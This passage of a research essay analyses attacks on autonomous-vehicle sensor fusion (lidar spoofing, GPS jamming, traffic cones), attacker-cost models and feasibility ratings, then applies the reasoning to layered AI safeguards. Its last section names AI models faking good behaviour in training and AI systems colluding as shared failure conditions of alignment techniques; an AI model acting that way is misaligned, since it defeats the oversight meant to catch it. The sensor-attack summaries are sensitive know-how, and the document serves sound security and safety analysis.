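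Researchers have tested parts of forced fallback separately. They have shut sensors down, turned a defense against real objects and made a filter reject good data, but in these studies they never forced a complete car to rely on one sensor and then attacked that sensor.

### Attacks that ignore fusion

The same experiments also give good evidence for fusion. Naive lidar spoofing failed more than 95% of the time against three of the four detectors, and random satellite errors almost never took Apollo's car into the oncoming lane. Radar also defeated the camera-and-lidar attack that Zhu and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers, regard fusion as a significant obstacle for attackers and cite benchmark tests in which it made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor.

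The benefit of fusion depends on how well it works in ordinary conditions. Shen and colleagues tested two other Kalman filters, built for general robotics. These filters' normal errors reached 1 to 2 metres on the Apollo recording, compared with about 5 centimetres in tests of Apollo's filter. With either of them, random satellite errors took the car off the road more than 95% of the time. Similarly, EPNet, which had many false alarms, was the only detector that naive lidar spoofing could fool.

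Fusion also made a small difference against the patches that Cheng and colleagues put on vehicles. A camera-only detector's confidence in the target fell by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the six fusion models. In both cases, confidence ended up too low for the vehicle to be reported, so the smaller drop would not have helped the car.

Attackers needed very different amounts of knowledge to get past fusion. Cheng and colleagues needed the complete model, while Shen and colleagues needed two well-chosen settings and a view of the car. The frustum attack required only the rough location of another vehicle. Designers therefore cannot assume that a fusion-aware attack will always require inside knowledge.

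Nobody knows on which side of this line most published attacks fall. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks on object detection or localization, of which researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion.

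## What an attack costs and how the cost is measured

Adding a second sensor that an attacker must beat may make a car much harder to attack or only slightly harder. Beating that sensor might take a year of laboratory work, or only a differently shaped piece of plastic. Engineers therefore have to measure the attacker's effort to find out how much sensor fusion protects the car.

### Effort in place of time

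Safety engineers measure how long a component runs before it fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) looked for an equivalent in security. Official ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, reflected the safeguards built into a system, but nobody could be sure that a system with a higher rating resisted attack better. Time to failure was also a poor measure, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

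One proposal is to measure the attacker's effort, which includes money, experience, ability and time, including time spent practising on another copy of the system. Effort makes sense as a measure even for attacks where the system's running time is irrelevant. For example, someone who plants a hidden flaw during development does nearly all the work before the system enters service, and the success of a bribe depends on its size.

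If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system is still secure after an attacker has spent effort e. (The curve that Gashi and colleagues calculated for encryption keys shows 1 − R(e).) To forecast breaches per year, an owner would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues treated that question separately because it concerns the attackers rather than the system, so a designer can work on R(e) without predicting how often anyone will attack.

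The simplest assumption is that every additional day of effort has the same chance of success. The probability of no breach after effort e is then R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the breach rate per unit of effort, and a hundred people who each spend one day are as likely to succeed as one person who spends a hundred days. That seems wrong for the altered traffic cone that Cao and colleagues designed, because each round of changes to its shape built on the last. A hundred people who each ran only the first few rounds would probably all fail.

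Littlewood and colleagues had doubts about the assumption too. Attackers try the most promising ideas first, which makes later effort less productive, but they also learn from failure, which makes it more productive. The two tendencies might cancel out. R(e) might also level off above zero, if no amount of effort is certain to breach the system. They thought these were questions for experiment, and wrote that they were far from a theory that could quantify the security of real systems. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward.

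### Scoring an attack

Companies that need to certify products cannot wait for such a theory, so they score effort by judgement. Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, calls the effort an attack requires its "attack potential". ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers a version of the same method as one of three ways to rate attacks. Analysts score five factors and add up the points. Pickford, Attale and colleagues, in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, give the vehicle standard's scores:

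| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week 0, under a month 1, under six months 4, up to three years 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

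Attack feasibility is high for a total of 13 or less, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

Under Common Criteria, elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill, such as familiarity with a type of product. Knowledge of the target means information about the particular product, which its maker may keep secret. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. An "easy" window means less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies. The factors can partly replace one another, since an expert or better equipment may save time.

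The scores have different uses in the two systems. A Common Criteria evaluator checks whether a product resists attackers up to a chosen level. If only an attacker above that level could exploit a weakness, the evaluator records it as "residual" and the product can still pass. Vehicle engineers rate risk by combining an attack's feasibility with the harm it could do. *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests Guiding Real L4* (Benyahya, Bergerat and colleagues, 2023) uses a risk table for a driverless shuttle in which an attack with the most severe impact has a risk of 5 out of 5 if its feasibility is high, but 1 if it is very low. The maker can then reduce the risk, avoid it by removing the component, share it or accept it.

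The method gives limited credit for sensor diversity. If an attack requires several kinds of expertise, evaluators normally count only the highest score. They may choose "several experts", worth two more points than "expert", when the fields are strictly different, as image recognition and laser electronics arguably are. Two clearly different sets of specialised equipment count as bespoke, which adds three points. A second sensor can therefore add five points through expertise and equipment, enough to move most medium-rated attacks down to low. Any further points must come from extra time, knowledge or access.

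Common Criteria acknowledges that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. A total of 20 points does not mean twice the effort of 10.

### Checking a published rating

Pickford and colleagues scored ten attacks on vehicle hardware, including one on tyre-pressure sensors. These sensors send readings by radio with no proof of their source, so an attacker up to 38 metres away can send false ones. The tyre-pressure attack scored 19 for elapsed time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 4 for opportunity and 4 for equipment, for a total of 36, which is rated as very low feasibility.

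More than half of the total comes from elapsed time, which Pickford and colleagues count from the date researchers published the attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a review, instead defines elapsed time as the time an attacker needs to identify the weakness and carry out the attack, much as Common Criteria does. The other four scores add up to 17. Under that definition, the total is 17 or 18 (medium feasibility) if the attacker needs less than a month, and 21 (low feasibility) if the attacker needs between one and six months. The published rating would be correct only if the attack took longer than six months.

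Pickford and colleagues count elapsed time from an attack's publication because makers have had time since then to fix the weakness. That is reasonable for flaws that makers have fixed, but it also makes an attack seem harder the longer its instructions have been public. For tyre sensors, they describe encryption as difficult because each sensor would need memory and the ability to encrypt. The choice of starting point matters even more for another example, in which an attacker sends malicious updates through garage diagnostic equipment. Its published total is 26, or very low feasibility, but 19 of those points are for elapsed time. If preparing the attack took less than six months, the total would be at most 11, or high feasibility.

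Their scores for a well-known remote attack on a Jeep add up to 25, the threshold for very low feasibility, but the label is "low". The total includes 4 points for specialised equipment, although the text says that the attack needs only a standard laptop. Without those points the total would be 21, and the label would be right.

Tyre sensors do not detect obstacles, so this example is of little use for judging attacks on cameras and lidar. The shuttle that Benyahya and colleagues studied, which carried up to 15 passengers in Geneva, is a closer case. They rated jamming or faking its satellite signals as highly feasible, along with hitting its camera or throwing paint at it. For practical tests, they chose attacks on satellite positioning and the mobile-network connection, partly because the equipment was cheap and the software freely available. But the procedure lists the vehicle's components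 and then the threats to each, so an analyst can follow it without considering what it would take to defeat the camera and lidar together.

Shimizu, Mori and colleagues (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Sensor Attack Resistance* that ISO/SAE 21434 does not deal with specific threats such as sensor attacks. They used a simulator to measure the effect of one such attack. A car with automatic emergency braking approached a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction, while an attacker ahead jammed the car's radar. The nearer the attacker and the stronger the signal, the more likely the car was to hit the pedestrian.

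The researchers then changed how much evidence the software required before it accepted an object. Requiring two detections in a row was generally safer under jamming than requiring nine out of twelve, though the car sometimes braked when there was no danger. The results come from a single simulated scenario, but they are closer to R(e) than a point total is, because signal strength and distance are physical quantities and a designer could look up what a transmitter of that strength costs.

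### The cheapest route

A simple model shows when a second sensor makes an attack more expensive. Let the cost of each use of an attack be

C = D/N + S + K + pF

D is the one-time cost of developing the attack, and N is the number of times attackers use it. S is the cost of reaching all the sensors involved, and K is the cost of coordinating separate attacks so that their effects agree. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the chance p of being caught multiplied by the cost F of being caught. If an attack works only half the time, the cost per success is twice C.

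Suppose an attacker wants a car to miss a van, and being caught costs $50,000. Someone who leaves an object at the roadside and walks away has a 1% chance of being caught. A team that has to stay there with a laser has a 4% chance. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Route | Development | Reaching the sensors | Coordination | Expected penalty | Cost if used once | Cost per use over 1,000 uses |
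|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | $5,000 | $200 | $0 | $500 | $5,700 | $705 |
| Camera and lidar attacked separately | $15,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $19,500 | $4,515 |
| One object that defeats both | $60,000 | $300 | $0 | $500 | $60,800 | $860 |

The first route works against a car with only a camera. If the maker adds a lidar and lets either sensor trigger braking, the attacker has to use one of the other two routes. This more than triples the minimum cost of a single attack, from $5,700 to $19,500. Over a thousand attacks, the minimum cost per attack rises by only 22%, from $705 to $860.

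The single object costs four times as much to develop as the separate attacks, but spread over a thousand uses, its development cost is $60 per use. The separate attacks still need a team, a laser and careful timing each time. With these figures, the single object is cheaper overall from the 13th use. In Littlewood and Strigini's root-server example, separate passwords raise S, whereas a shared back door is mostly a development cost.

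An added sensor improves security only if it blocks the attacker's cheapest route or makes that route more expensive. Suppose the maker adds a radar but requires two of the three sensors to agree. An attacker who silences the camera and lidar can still hide the van, so the cost doesn't rise. It may fall if the radar and one of the other sensors are cheaper to silence together.

The cheapest attack may also bypass a sensor instead of fooling it. Littlewood and colleagues count bribery and blackmail as attacks on the system. If a mechanic would secretly disable the lidar for $3,000, and the risk of being caught did not rise, a single attack would cost $8,700 instead of $19,500. The lidar would then add $3,000 to the attacker's costs, and a better lidar would add no more unless it were also harder for the mechanic to disable.

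### How far attackers can spread the cost

The difference between $705 and $860 is small only if attackers can reuse the object with little new work. The results of Zhu and colleagues cast doubt on this, because their attack almost always failed when they put the objects in random places. If $10,000 of the $60,000 development cost recurred at every site, each use would cost $10,850 even over a thousand uses. Separate attacks would again be cheapest, at $4,515, and the lidar would have raised the attacker's cost more than sixfold.

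Other evidence suggests that attacks can be reused, since the objects that Cao and colleagues designed for one pair of detectors usually worked against another. Neither study estimates the cost of preparing for a second site, so it is unclear whether the lidar adds a fifth to the attacker's cost or multiplies it by six.

The risk of being caught also limits reuse. If that risk is 1% per use, one person can expect about 100 uses before being caught. Spread over 100 uses, the object costs $1,400 per use, almost twice the $750 for attacking a camera alone. But if the designer sells or publishes the object's shape, many people can share the thousand uses, so catching one of them does not stop the rest.

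An attack can take much more skill to develop than to repeat, so a single feasibility score cannot represent both the person who builds the tool and the person who buys it. One attack on a Tesla copies the wireless key. Pickford and colleagues say that building the device takes specialist skill but using it takes much less, and that it works on any unpatched key with the same flaw. They give the attack a total of 14, just inside medium feasibility. If the next user needs no special skill, the three points for expertise disappear and the attack becomes highly feasible.

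In another attack, researchers trained a neural network to recover part of a key from the power consumption of its chip. Once the network was trained, ten recordings, made in less than ten seconds, cut the remaining search from 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁴⁰. Tools for winding back a car's mileage are even more widespread. They are sold online and often work on several makes of car. Pickford and colleagues give this attack no points for time or expertise.

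A rating can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the car. Common Criteria calls for evaluators of combined products to re-examine known weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. AI tools could have this effect. If one allowed a proficient attacker to do in three weeks what would take an expert three months, the total would fall by six points, three for expertise and three for time. That would raise any attack rated low or medium by at least one level.

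Designers can make attacks harder to reuse. A software update that defeats a published object forces attackers to pay for development again. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that extra sensors do not stop an attacker who knows the targeted sensor and prepares for it. They propose combining redundancy and diversity with "shuffle functions", which periodically change the vehicle's software, communication channels and settings so that attackers cannot rely on predictable behaviour. In the model, shuffling reduces N. They tested the detection of a blinded camera and altered software on a small test vehicle, but did not measure how much shuffling would cost an attacker.

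### Attackers who will pay

A higher price deters attackers only if it exceeds what they expect to gain. Littlewood and colleagues list money, revenge, curiosity and personal satisfaction among the rewards, and point out that the attacker's gain need not equal the owner's loss. A prankster who values blocking a road at $1,000 would pay $860 for the attack but not $4,515, even if the crash cost the victim far more.

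Common Criteria discusses motivation separately from the five factors and warns that the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation, except at the extremes. A highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire whatever skill and equipment the attack needs. The expected penalty also drops out of the cost if the attacker does not mind being caught. Without that penalty, the separate attacks in the invented example would cost $17,500 for a single use, and the shared object would cost $360 per use over a thousand uses.

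A hostile government could afford any route in the table. Raising the price from $5,700 to $19,500 may stop many private attackers, but it would hardly matter to a government unless the extra work delayed the attack or exposed the people involved. Against such an opponent, the designer needs to know whether R(e) stays well above zero when e is very large.

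## Coordination, aiming and being there in person

An attacker with plenty of money still has to make the attack work on a real road, where the target moves, the light changes and each lidar produces a new scan about ten times a second. Someone who attacks a camera and a lidar separately has to deal with these conditions twice and also make the two effects consistent with each other.

### Precision, continuity and closeness

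Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers covering cars, drones and ground robots. They traced each kind of attack from the false sensor reading to its physical effect, asking at every stage what sort of error would get through to the next. Precision, continuity and closeness to the vehicle were recurring hurdles for attackers.

Precision is how accurately an attacker can produce the intended error. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and ignorance of the car's equipment all reduce it. Some published attacks rely on information that nobody at the roadside would have. Li and colleagues simulated a false-trajectory attack, which Zhang and colleagues doubt partly because the attacker would need the target car's own lidar data to plan it.

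Continuity is the ability to keep an error going from one frame to the next. Tracking software keeps track of an object through a few missed detections, so a hiding attack has to work in almost every frame. Suppose an attack hides a van from the lidar in 90% of frames, and the attacker needs ten successful frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the attacker also needs a separate, equally effective attack to hide the van from the camera, both attacks succeed in 81% of frames and the chance of ten in a row falls to 12%. Real frames are not independent, since a well-aimed laser tends to stay well aimed, so both figures are probably too low, but the second attack still makes a long run of successes harder.

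Closeness matters because a car brakes hard or hits something only when the error involves an object near its path. Sensors also collect the most data about nearby objects, which return more lidar points and fill more of the camera image. An attack therefore tends to be weakest at the distance where it could do the most harm, as in the road test by Zhu and colleagues.

Ordinary software can also stop an attack that succeeded in the laboratory. In one study, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that lidar errors would cause the software to predict that the car would move. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo does not predict paths for stationary objects, so the attack should not work against Apollo.

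These assessments are expert judgements rather than measurements. Two specialists analysed each attack separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen security researchers later checked analyses of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated the analyses correct or largely correct on each point. Only 53% approved of how the method represents uncertainty.

### What four tests out of 59 can show

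Only four of the 59 attacks on detection or localization in the review had been tested against sensor fusion. Many of the other 55 may fail against a car that compares data from its sensors, because an object missing from the lidar data can still appear in the camera image. The experiments on those 55 attacks therefore don't show that fused systems are unsafe.

The same count is a problem for anyone who relies on fusion, because it is compatible with fusion stopping all 55 attacks or hardly any of them. The few existing tests do not settle the matter, since researchers who test against fusion have often designed the attack to beat it.

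Khan and colleagues give some reasons for the shortage of tests. Attacking several sensors at once requires either expensive hardware or a simulator that models all of them realistically. Few academics have access to commercial fusion software, and research groups seldom have the necessary combination of expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering. Only 15 of the 48 papers in their review include any real-world testing.

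The shortage is weak evidence that fusion makes attacks harder. An attacker would face many of the same difficulties as researchers, but only researchers need a closed track, a safety driver and results that other people can reproduce.

### Newer lidars and better lasers

Such obstacles can change quickly, as lidar spoofing shows. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on nine lidars, three early-generation and six newer. Earlier researchers had concentrated on one early model, the VLP-16.

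Many newer lidars vary the interval between their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict the next pulse and therefore cannot place a false echo at a chosen distance. Another model uses pulse fingerprinting, which means it sends pulses in pairs with a changing gap between them and rejects echoes that do not have the right gap. Makers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also blocked many of the earlier attacks. Of the lidars on which the researchers measured false points, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a shape of their choice, an ability that earlier phantom attacks relied on.

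Meanwhile, better optics and electronics let Sato and colleagues add more than 6,000 false points to a VLP-16 scan, compared with about 200 in earlier phantom attacks. A realistic car at close range needs about 2,000, so an attacker no longer has to exploit a flaw that makes the detection software mistake a sparse set of points for a car. They also found a simpler hiding attack that scatters an object's points instead of placing them precisely. This attack does not depend on predicting the lidar's pulses, so randomizing the pulse timing does not prevent it. Outdoors, it hid five real cars from Apollo's lidar detector for more than ten seconds.

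Sato and colleagues then simulated a car running Apollo that approached a stationary vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour. When the hiding attack began 18 metres away or more, the car crashed in all ten runs with each of two early lidars and with a newer one that randomizes its timing. With the fingerprinted lidar it never crashed, although the attack still made Apollo's detector miss the vehicle in up to 32% of cases. They think this happened too rarely to fool the tracking software, an example of the continuity hurdle.

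Training data made a large difference too. The researchers tested five versions of one detector design, each trained on a different driving dataset. Two versions could recognise a car from as few as ten lidar points, so it was hard to hide a real car from them but easy to fool them with a phantom one. Two others had the opposite weakness. A voting rule involves the same trade-off, but its designer sets the balance explicitly by choosing k, while in these detectors it resulted from the training data.

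Makers can only strengthen fingerprinting so far, because a more elaborate fingerprint needs more pulses and the total laser power has to stay safe for human eyes. If a lidar divides its power among N pulses, its range falls by a factor of roughly √N, so using four pulses instead of one would halve the range.

### Hitting a lidar at 60 kilometres per hour

In most earlier demonstrations the lidar stood still. The fastest target moved at 5 kilometres per hour, and no attack worked from more than 15 metres away. At 100 metres, a one-degree aiming error makes the laser miss by 1.7 metres, so an attack that works in a car park may fail on a main road.

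Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), built a roadside device that finds a lidar, follows it and aims automatically. On a closed road, a human driver took a lidar-equipped car past a pedestrian at up to 60 kilometres per hour, while the device attacked from as far as 110 metres away. They tested two newer lidars, one of them with fingerprinting, and used a different attack and detector for each. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures with the attack are for 60 kilometres per hour:

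| Distance to pedestrian | Without fingerprinting, no attack | Without fingerprinting, attack | With fingerprinting, no attack | With fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

A car at this speed needs about 20 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting hid the pedestrian for nearly the whole stretch in which braking could still have prevented a collision.

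The attack on the fingerprinted lidar clearly worked beyond 40 metres but had no measurable effect in the last stretch before the braking point. The paper reports a 50% success rate between 20 and 30 metres, but the detector missed the pedestrian just as often there without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at shorter range mainly to their device, which has to pick up the lidar's own light and sometimes failed to. They expect better equipment or software to fix this.

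In a separate stationary test, the new attack hid a car from a lidar 12 metres away, succeeding 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The lidar was the same fingerprinted model that had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study. Fingerprinting had made hiding a car harder, and within about a year the same research group had made it easier again. It is still harder than it was before fingerprinting, because the new attack needs some knowledge of how the target lidar scans and a clear view of its light.

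In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues put the cost at about $2,300 for the device and $10,000 for laboratory instruments such as power supplies. They also list the engineering work as a major expense. Cheaper instruments could replace the most expensive one, so skill is probably a greater obstacle than money. The researchers informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving before publishing, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

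Finally, they attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware. At 5 kilometres per hour, it hit an inflatable car; without the attack, it had stopped 7 metres short. In another run, at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

That vehicle carried an early-generation lidar and detected obstacles from lidar data alone, so the experiments show that an attacker can aim at a moving car, but they do not test fusion. Sato and colleagues call fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense" and point to known attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, but they did not combine any of those attacks with their own. Their device follows one lidar at a time. An attacker could use several devices against several lidars, but would need a different attack for a camera or radar, and that attack would also have to stay on target.

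### A phantom for two sensors

Khan and colleagues propose an attack in which one device would project an infrared image of a pedestrian into the car's camera while another added matching points to the lidar scan. The attacker would need a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away and a rough idea of how the sensors are mounted. The image and the lidar points would have to appear within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels 83 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of most pedestrians.

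The evidence for this attack is a simulation on recorded data. Khan and colleagues pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar scan. In the one result they show, the detector identified the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They do not claim the attack would work on a road, and they give several reasons it might not. For instance, car cameras filter out most infrared light, and a beam strong enough to get through the filter may swamp the image instead of forming a picture.

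The choice of detector is a more serious problem. Khan and colleagues call PointPillars a fusion model when they describe the test, but earlier in the paper they list it among the programs that use only lidar data. If they ran the standard version, the pasted image did not affect the result. The test would then show only that a well-drawn lidar phantom fools a lidar detector, which was already known.

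Zhang and colleagues list joint attacks on camera and lidar, and on satellite and inertial positioning, among the threats that researchers have barely explored. They also suggest attacks that need much less precision. An attacker outside the car can sometimes overload the detection software with a patch in the camera's view or false lidar points, which delays one sensor's results. In a test on recorded data, they delayed the lidar by one second, and BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. This attacker doesn't have to draw anything in a particular place, but still has to cause a long enough delay at a moment when it matters.

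### What being there costs

A person who breaks into a computer network can attack thousands of machines from another country, but the laser device has to be within about 100 metres of its target, with a clear view of the lidar. In its present form, it also needs a straight, flat road and advance knowledge of the lidar's height. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour takes a little over five seconds to get from 110 metres away to 20 metres away, and the attack has to work in that time.

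The device can attack only one lidar at a time. Attacking 1,000 cars at once would take 1,000 devices, costing about $12 million at the researchers' prices, and 1,000 suitable places to put them. In the cost model, development becomes cheap when attackers share a design, but the cost of devices and their placement recurs with every use.

Being there in person also exposes the attacker. People cannot see the laser, but the hiding attack leaves an unusual scatter of points in the lidar data, which Sato and colleagues think software could recognise fairly easily. A company that stored the data would know where and when the attack happened. An attacker might leave an automatic device to run unattended, but would then risk losing it and leaving evidence.

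A second car nearby, with its own view of the road, may still detect the van that the first car has lost. Zhang and colleagues describe defenses in which vehicles share their detections and look for disagreements. These defenses need reliable communication and a way to deal with vehicles that send false reports.

An altered object left at the roadside avoids some of these limits. The attacker has to be there only long enough to put it down, and the object can affect every car with vulnerable software that approaches from the right direction. But anyone can find it, photograph it and take it away. If the attack depends on exact positions, as the one by Zhu and colleagues did, a gust of wind may spoil it.

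Radio interference with satellite navigation reaches much further. The signals are very faint by the time they arrive from orbit, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out for every receiver over a wide area. However, the attacker has little control over what happens to any one vehicle. In the attack that Shen and colleagues modelled, the attacker has to follow a car to push it out of its lane, and so can target only one car at a time.

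### Interference with aircraft and ships

Interference over wide areas is already common outside the laboratory. The International Air Transport Association reported in 2025 that GPS signal losses on aircraft more than tripled between 2021 and 2024. The maritime-data company Windward counted more than 900 ships affected by interference in and around the Persian Gulf in June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran.

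Much of this interference comes from armed forces that want to confuse drones and missiles, but it also affects the airliners and merchant ships that happen to be in range. It shows that attackers with a state's resources can interfere with many vehicles at once, but not that they can steer them.

Aircraft usually cope because they also carry inertial sensors and can navigate by radio beacons on the ground, neither of which is affected by jamming the satellite signal. This is evidence that sensor diversity helps against deliberate interference, although the people responsible were mostly not trying to defeat the aircraft's other instruments. The protection is also incomplete, because satellite positions feed other equipment on board, including the system that warns pilots of high ground, and false positions have set off false warnings. Crews who hear many of these may learn to ignore them,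 which is dangerous, as Flight 603 showed.

A car has similar alternatives, since it can match lidar scans to a map and measure its own motion. A car should handle losing the signal more easily than receiving a plausible false position, because its software can detect the loss.

### Making the car stop

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with a much simpler method, putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped and waited for someone to remove the cones. The protesters objected to the companies' plans to expand in the city and posted videos of the stranded cars to publicise their campaign.

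The protesters used an ordinary cone and did not need to make any sensor report something false. A car with an unexplained object on its bonnet is right to stay still, and more sensors would only detect the object more reliably. The attack took no development and hardly any money. Someone had to walk up to each car, but the risk of being seen does little to deter people who film themselves for a campaign.

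Subtler versions exploit "planning denial-of-service" weaknesses, in which objects at well-chosen spots make the planning software brake or take a detour when it could safely continue. Zhang and colleagues describe work that searched for these weaknesses. The sensors can all detect the objects correctly, so comparing their readings reveals nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that false lidar objects beside the road could have the same effect, so the attacker would not need to place real ones. The phantom wall that blocked the Autoware vehicle shows that a laser can keep a car with lidar-only detection at a standstill.

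Sato and colleagues recommend that a car check whether its sensors are working and fall back to something safer, such as driving more slowly, if they are not. This has the same drawback as stopping whenever the sensors disagree, because an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic can jam the lidar crudely and the car will slow down.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how far such an effect can spread. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped, some of them at junctions. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that so many did this at once that the requests piled up. Nobody had attacked the cars, and the disruption did not require their sensors to fail, because the weakness they shared was in how they handled uncertainty.

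The cone protest shows that some real attackers bypass fusion, but a few well-publicised incidents cannot show how common this is. Protesters want publicity, whereas someone who quietly fooled a car's sensors would have no reason to announce it, and the result might pass for a software fault. A cone is also enough only for some goals, such as blocking a street or embarrassing a company. Someone who wants the car to hit a van still has to defeat its perception or tamper with the car.

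How much a stopping attack harms the companies depends largely on how long the car stays where it is. If remote staff can recognise a cone through the cameras and send someone to remove it, the street may be clear in minutes. A car that can pull over before it stops does less harm than one that halts in a junction.

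## How far the reasoning carries over to layered AI safeguards

No single safeguard reliably stops people from using an AI model to plan a crime, so companies that offer models to the public layer several safeguards and expect one to catch what another misses. Carmakers fit several kinds of sensor for much the same reason.

### The usual layers

The first layer is the model itself. Its developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, and has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers sort text into harmless and harmful. They check the user's message before the model answers, and the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. The company can also close an account, or ask for proof of identity before opening one.

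The usual argument for layering AI safeguards appears in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Every safeguard in the review has known weaknesses, so it recommends "layers of independent safeguards", any of which can still prevent harm if another fails. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infection though none always works. Some layers, such as controls on the materials for a biological weapon, lie outside the AI system. An interim update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already found that developers were adopting this approach.

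*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it described the model's safeguards as its strongest so far, designed to reduce misuse while preserving legitimate uses.

The argument depends heavily on safeguards failing independently, and the comparison with infection makes that assumption look safer than it is. Vaccines and hand-washing work in quite different ways, and a virus can't study a household's precautions before it enters, but people who want to misuse a model can study its safeguards first.

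### Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten

Dung and Mai show how much the benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose there are ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but one in ten, the same as with a single technique, if they always fail together.

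To find out which case is closer to the truth, they compared seven techniques for building AI systems that do no harm of their own accord, a goal known as alignment. They asked which of seven conditions would give each technique a real chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling to accept what the technique costs in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
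- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table counts the conditions that Dung and Mai mark against each technique:

| Technique | Method | Conditions marked as a weakness | Unclear |
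|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
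| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. But they share five weaknesses, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them carries high risk, even in combination. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one weakness, dangerous behaviour in new situations. However, nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. If the techniques in use turn out to fail together,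 they think companies should be more cautious about developing and releasing powerful systems.

The ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory, and not all of them match the text. In the table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Adding those two would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four. They recommend iterated amplification and Scientist AI for having the fewest weaknesses, but with four, iterated amplification would no longer qualify.

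Sharing a weakness is also different from failing together. The covariance formula for two sensors uses the frequency of each situation and each sensor's probability of failing in it, whereas Dung and Mai's table records only that a failure is possible. Two techniques that are both weak against faked good behaviour might each miss one case in 100, but not the same cases. However, six of the seven techniques are weak against dangerous behaviour in new situations, and if that behaviour is common, their differences on the other six conditions may hardly matter. Determining how much the shared weaknesses matter would require measuring how often the techniques fail together.

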